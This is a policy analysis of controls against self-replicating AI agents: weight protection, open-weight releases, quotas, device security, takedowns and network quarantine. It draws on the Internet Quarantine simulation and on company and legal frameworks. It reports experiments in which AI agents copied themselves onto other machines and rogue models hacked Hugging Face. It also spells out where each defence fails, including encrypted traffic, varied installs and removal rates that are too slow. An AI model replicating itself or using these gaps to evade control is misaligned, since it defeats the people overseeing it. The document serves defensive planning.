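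A company that keeps its model's weights private can try to stop thieves and the model itself from copying them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists protections it planned in October 2024. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar controls, including encryption and approval by several people. Anthropic has also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights are so large that this limit makes stealing them slow.

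These protections must be stricter against replication than against some other dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) doesn't require its third tier of security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat behind that tier involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees able to steal one add little to the risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to a self-replicating model, because one stolen copy is enough to start a population.

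Even perfect protection of private weights would leave open-weight models available. In Palisade's tests, Claude never accessed its own weights and installed a Qwen model instead. Such protection therefore limits how capable an escaped population can be, but it can't prevent one from forming.

If a model can replicate, testing before release can reveal this while its developer still has the only copy. But a model may do better in the real world than in a test, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers could also miss an ability that appears only in large groups of agents, as in the example where a group of 16 fails and a group of 463 succeeds.

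A test also has to lead to a decision. In July 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some experts thought the models that hacked Hugging Face may already have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Testing can therefore give warning before release, but in both cases OpenAI itself decided whether a model had crossed the line.

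### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model to stop refusing requests, and no company sees what its copies are doing. A developer can withdraw a hosted model the same day it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can take back published weights. For people who worry about replication, this permanence is the main argument for restricting releases.

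Supporters of open release reply that defenders need these models too. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending details of its network to an AI company, and no outside company can cut off its access during an attack. Researchers also rely on open-weight models. The Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic experiments all used them, and others can repeat such work because they can download the same files. Restrictions would also give a few companies more control over a technology that many others depend on.

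Supporters of open-weight releases also ask how much danger a new model adds beyond that of existing ones. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. The evidence for restrictions is stronger now, because experiments have since shown for the first time an open-weight model breaking into a machine and copying itself there. But those experiments used easy targets, and they don't measure how much danger any particular release would add.

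The survey by Halstead and Righetti offers some evidence about policy, although it concerns worms that people build with AI's help. Respondents expected safeguards on proprietary models to hinder mainly less skilled attackers, since skilled ones could probably get around them. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open model as capable as Claude Mythos, without safeguards, would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit. The median respondent thought a four-month head start for defenders would help, which supports delaying some releases more strongly than it supports banning them permanently.

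The two sides could agree about many models. A model that can't complete the copying cycle adds little to the replication threat, so that threat is no reason to withhold it. The hardest case would be a small model that could complete the cycle on cheap household devices. Releasing it would make millions of poorly protected machines usable for replication, and the developer could not reverse this. A developer could test for this ability before release and delay publication if the model had it. But GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models, which did best among open-weight models in the replication tests, come from Chinese companies, so an American rule alone would not stop their release.

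### Permission, quotas and budgets

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing that proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Taken literally, this forbids an ability that some open-weight models have since shown in easy conditions. It is more practical as a rule about permission, because a company or cloud platform can refuse to start another agent until a person agrees.

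Human approval would turn exponential growth into steady growth. If reviewers approve at most 100 copies a day, the permitted population can grow by only 100 a day, however many the agents request. Reviewing each copy would be slow for a company like OpenAI, which has run about 10,000 agents at once. A quota is more convenient because a person can approve a maximum number of copies in advance.

The quota has to cover the whole lineage. Suppose an agent may spend $240 a day, and each running agent, including the first, costs $24 a day. If all its descendants share that budget, no more than ten agents can run. But if every copy gets its own $240, each can pay for more copies, and the quota doesn't stop the growth. A limit on how many copies each agent may make fails in the same way, unless the limit is one copy per lifetime, which would keep R from rising above 1.

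Cloud providers already limit how many machines a new account can start, mainly because of fraud and unpaid bills. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such quotas hold when an agent tries to exceed them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found that agents often made more copies than a job required, which is a reason to want quotas but little evidence of how well they would work.

Quotas apply only to agents on platforms that enforce them, so they would not change the R of an escaped population, such as copies running on hijacked television boxes. Quotas would still be useful because they limit the authorised population, whose growth supplied more and more escapes in Cadotte's example.

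### Replicators that depend on their operator

A developer could also build the need for permission into the replicator itself. People who worried about self-replicating machines proposed this long before AI agents existed. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, co-sponsored a workshop on safety rules for machines that build things molecule by molecule. Some of these machines might be able to copy themselves.

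The Foresight Institute's later *Foresight Guidelines* recommend that a self-replicating device depend on a fuel or "vitamins" that do not exist in nature, so that an escaped device would run out and stop reproducing. Another design requires the operator to broadcast a signal before the device can replicate. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) describes a version in which the operator transmits encrypted building instructions to a machine that stores none.

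Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a replicator doesn't have to carry its own complete plans, the way living things and von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton do. In a broadcast design, it receives its instructions from outside, and in a vitamin design, it needs a component it can't make itself. They judged that these designs would eliminate almost any possibility of replication outside a highly artificial setting, although nobody had built such machines. Biology has since provided some support. In 2015 researchers reported bacteria that needed an artificial amino acid to survive, and very few escaped this dependence in the laboratory.

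The Foresight Institute also wanted devices to have end dates and to leave audit trails. It proposed encrypting a device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. A damaged descendant would then fail completely instead of passing on a small change that helped it survive. This would guard against selection that can defeat a kill switch.

A replicator that runs on a hosted model already resembles the broadcast design, but it depends only weakly on any one model because it can switch to another. A replicator that copies its own weights needs only a suitable computer and electricity, both of which are common.

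Developers can't make models they have already released depend on outside permission to run. Downloaded copies work without contacting anyone, and releasing a new version with a built-in check would not change them. Anyone who controls the machine can also remove a check that exists only in software, possibly with only a small change to the code, whereas a device that lacks a chemical can't get it by changing its instructions. A check built into computer chips would be harder to remove, but the chips already in use don't have one.

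Jacobstein conceded a similar limit for nanotechnology. Responsible organisations could make their devices very safe, but a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that spread in nature. A built-in dependence therefore protects much better against accidents than against deliberate release.

### Fewer machines to run on

Controls on carrying capacity lower the level at which growth stops, and may also lower R. If copies try machines at random, protecting 60% of the vulnerable ones reduces an R of 2.5 to 1, because 60% of the attempts that would have worked now fail. If copies can tell in advance which machines are vulnerable, they waste few attempts on the others, so protection mostly lowers the level at which growth stops.

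**Customer checks.** Cloud providers could verify who is renting large amounts of computing power and ask what it is for. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers should verify the identity of foreign customers. Checks would make it harder for a replicator to rent machines, and might force it to pay more for them. In the earlier example of a population earning $1 million a day, tripling the rent would cut the copies it could support from 42,000 to about 14,000. Nobody appears to have measured how large the effect of checks would be. Copies could still use hijacked machines or providers in countries without such rules.

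**Device security.** Manufacturers could stop selling devices with shared factory passwords, which allowed Mirai to spread, and could supply security updates for longer. British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices since April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require security updates for products with digital components from December 2027. Such laws work slowly because they apply to new products. If television boxes last three years on average, about half of those in use today will still be in use in two years. Makers of unofficial boxes may also ignore the rules, and online shops and customs officers would then have to keep those boxes off the market.

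A device law alone would not stop a replicator, even if it were very successful. If it removed nine in ten of the two million boxes in the Kimwolf example, the ceiling would fall from 133,000 copies to about 13,300, which would greatly reduce the damage the copies could do. But in the worst case, with an R of about 250, the remaining boxes could still leave R at 25. A population doubling every three days would reach the lower ceiling only about ten days sooner than the higher one.

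**Faster patching.** *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that most machines vulnerable to Code Red had been patched within 16 days of the outbreak, but thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. A population that doubles every three days grows about 40-fold in 16 days. Software makers could speed up patching by installing fixes automatically, as many now do. In 2003 Moore and colleagues doubted that hundreds of thousands of organisations would trust a central authority to install fixes. Faster patching would be less effective against an agent that can look for another way in, unless defenders also use AI to find and fix other flaws.

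### Removing copies faster

Companies that find a copy could tell others what to look for. In the earlier example, the population would double every three days if nobody removed any copies, half of the copies were still running after ten days, and R was about 3.3. Shared alerts would have to cut that ten-day half-life to less than three days to bring R below 1.

Existing legal deadlines for reporting incidents are poorly suited to this. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights. If nobody removed copies in the meantime, the population in the example would grow about threefold in five days and 32-fold in 15. The reports also go to governments,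 which would then have to warn the companies and network operators that can remove copies.

Police, courts and technology companies can also remove many copies at once in a coordinated takedown. A single takedown only delays growth, but repeated ones can stop it if each removes enough copies. If the population doubles every three days, a weekly takedown must remove more than 80% of copies, and a monthly one more than 99.9%. Removing that many each month seems unachievable, given how botnets such as Emotet and Kimwolf have recovered. More frequent takedowns would be more realistic, but police forces in several countries would have to continue them for months.

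Network quarantine means cutting an infected machine off from the internet or blocking the traffic that would infect others. Internet providers have done this successfully on a small scale against the Mirai malware, but their pace of about 18% of infected machines a day would only slow a replicator whose population doubles every three days.

### The *Internet Quarantine* simulation

Moore and colleagues carried out the most careful study of large-scale quarantine, simulating a worm modelled on Code Red. They placed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses and had each infected machine try ten random addresses a second. At that rate, an infected machine finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubles roughly every 14 minutes. The researchers ran each version at least 100 times and judged a defence by its 95th-percentile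 outbreak, which is close to the worst case. They called a defence completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours.

"Internet Quarantine" compared two ways of blocking the Code Red worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, while content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm. With every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting worked only if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, while filtering allowed them two hours. Blacklisting is harder because defenders have to identify every newly infected machine before it infects another, whereas filtering needs only one description of the worm to block all its copies.

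Faster worms left much less time to react. If each infected machine tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes, or filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

Moore and colleagues then stopped assuming that everyone takes part and placed the infected machines on a map of the real internet. They kept the two-hour reaction time and used content filtering.

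| Who filters traffic | Result after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | More than 25% of vulnerable machines infected |
| The 20 largest internet providers | A minority infected |
| The 40 largest internet providers | Less than 5% infected |

Large providers are more effective than customer networks because they carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest could block about 88% of the routes between vulnerable machines, while customer networks in three quarters of the internet could block about 75%. Half of the customer networks, more than 5,000, achieved less than the 100 largest providers. But even those 100 providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, no matter how quickly they reacted, because it spread through the few routes they did not cover.

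Defenders would have much longer to react to a slower population. The 20-minute limit for blacklisting is the average time an infected machine takes to infect another, so meeting it keeps R below 1. For a replicator that doubles every three days, that limit would be 4.3 days, and scaling the two-hour limit for filtering by the same factor gives about 26 days. People could meet either deadline without automatic systems. But at the 53-minute doubling time of Palisade's simulator, defenders would have 76 minutes for blacklisting and less than eight hours for filtering.

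Filtering may not keep its advantage over blacklisting against self-replicating AI. Moore and colleagues note that filtering works no better than blacklisting if a worm changes so much that each infected machine needs its own description. Palisade's agents installed their copies differently from run to run, and encryption now hides the content of most internet traffic from providers. Defenders should therefore plan around the 4.3-day limit and treat the 26 days as a best case.

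Whether participation must be nearly complete depends partly on how fast the worm spreads. Moore and colleagues left out the cleaning of infected machines because people would be too slow to do it during a 24-hour outbreak. Against a slow replicator, cleaning and blocking can work together. If filters recognise the traffic and block 75% of routes, a copying rate of 23% a day falls to about 6%. Removing slightly more than 6% of copies a day would then shrink the population, and internet providers removed Mirai at about three times that rate. The finding that large providers matter most should hold at any speed, at least for copies that spread across the internet.

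Moore and colleagues also discuss throttling, which limits how often a machine can contact new addresses. If every machine used it, throttling could slow a worm up to tenfold, but the worm would still grow exponentially. A tenfold slowdown would reduce the R of the replicator described earlier from 2.5 to 0.25, because defenders would have time to remove the copies. However, a limit on new contacts would hardly affect an AI agent that needs only one new machine every four days. A limit on large uploads would affect it more. At one gigabyte a day, sending the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, though the new machine might be able to download them from a public site instead.

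### What companies and laws require

Anthropic used to treat autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. At that time, it had also committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic downgraded the trigger to a checkpoint in October 2024. It explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at that level called for third-tier safeguards. In the 2025 policy, the checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this ability as a step towards systems that could earn money and use it to run copies of themselves.

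Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has a threshold for replication. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include much stronger protection of model weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

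OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved replication to the company's "research categories" in April 2025. These cover areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. To meet them, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it was still working on threat models and tests for the research categories. Palisade's results have since made copying easier to measure, which weakens one possible reason for not formally tracking replication, but nobody has measured how long copies survive.

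OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering replication. Its highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. That would describe a successful replicator, although the framework does not name copying as a trigger and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for AI that could acquire resources and run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company left it out of the February 2025 version.

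Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects that OpenAI defends only against dangers that someone can lay out in detail. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz calls this approach "doomed", particularly for autonomous replication. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the research categories but raises some concern about whether OpenAI would notice a model undermining its safeguards.

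Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* is more critical, and claims that the companies relaxed their rules in near-perfect step with the rise in capability. The dates don't fit that claim well, because Anthropic's downgrade and OpenAI's change both came before May 2025, when Anthropic released the model that scored 6%. Only Anthropic's final removal of the threshold, in February 2026, falls within the period of rapid improvement. The article's concern is still reasonable, since neither company has restored the threshold after Palisade's results.

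The companies' decision is easier to defend for their largest models, which may well reach a threshold for cyberattacks or automated research before they could sustain a rogue population. OpenAI's warning about Astra is an example. But a small open-weight model might be able to spread across household devices while remaining far below the thresholds for other capabilities.

The law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, but neither requires a replication threshold, so a company that drops its own doesn't have to restore it. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with the California law, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An AI population could spread widely before it did that much harm.

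The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, list models that make copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to consider self-replication when they identify risks.

Small models mostly fall outside these laws. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk, although it can also designate smaller ones. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A model of the size that Anthropic expects to replicate across household devices could therefore fall below both thresholds.

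| Control | Quantity changed | Who has to act | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Supply of escapes | AI companies | Claude could not copy its own weights in Palisade's tests | Open-weight models remain available |
| Delaying or restricting open releases | Supply of escapes | Developers and governments | A small survey about worms that people build with AI (Halstead and Righetti) | Nobody can recall earlier releases, and defenders lose access too |
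| Testing before release | Supply of escapes | Developers and outside testers | Tests have detected parts of the copying cycle | Companies decide what follows from a result |
| Permission, quotas and shared budgets | Copying rate of permitted agents | AI companies and cloud providers | Arithmetic, and limits that cloud providers already use | No effect on copies that have escaped |
| Built-in dependence on an operator | Copying rate | Developers | Designs for nanotechnology and experiments with bacteria | Impossible to add to released models |
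| Customer checks | Carrying capacity | Cloud providers and governments | No published measurement of the effect | Hijacked machines and providers in other countries |
| Device security | Carrying capacity, and sometimes R | Manufacturers, shops and governments | Mirai spread through factory passwords | Old and unofficial devices stay in use for years |
| Faster patching | Carrying capacity, and sometimes R | Software makers and owners | Patching made Code Red's second outbreak smaller | An agent may find another way in |
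| Shared alerts | Removal rate | AI companies, security firms and governments | No test on AI replicators | Legal deadlines are long, and reports go to governments first |
| Takedowns | Removal rate | Police, courts and technology companies | Several botnets shrank and then recovered | Operations have to be frequent and cross borders |
| Network filtering and quarantine | Copying rate and removal rate | Large internet providers | The simulation by Moore and colleagues, and the clean-up of Mirai | Copies may have no recognisable traffic |
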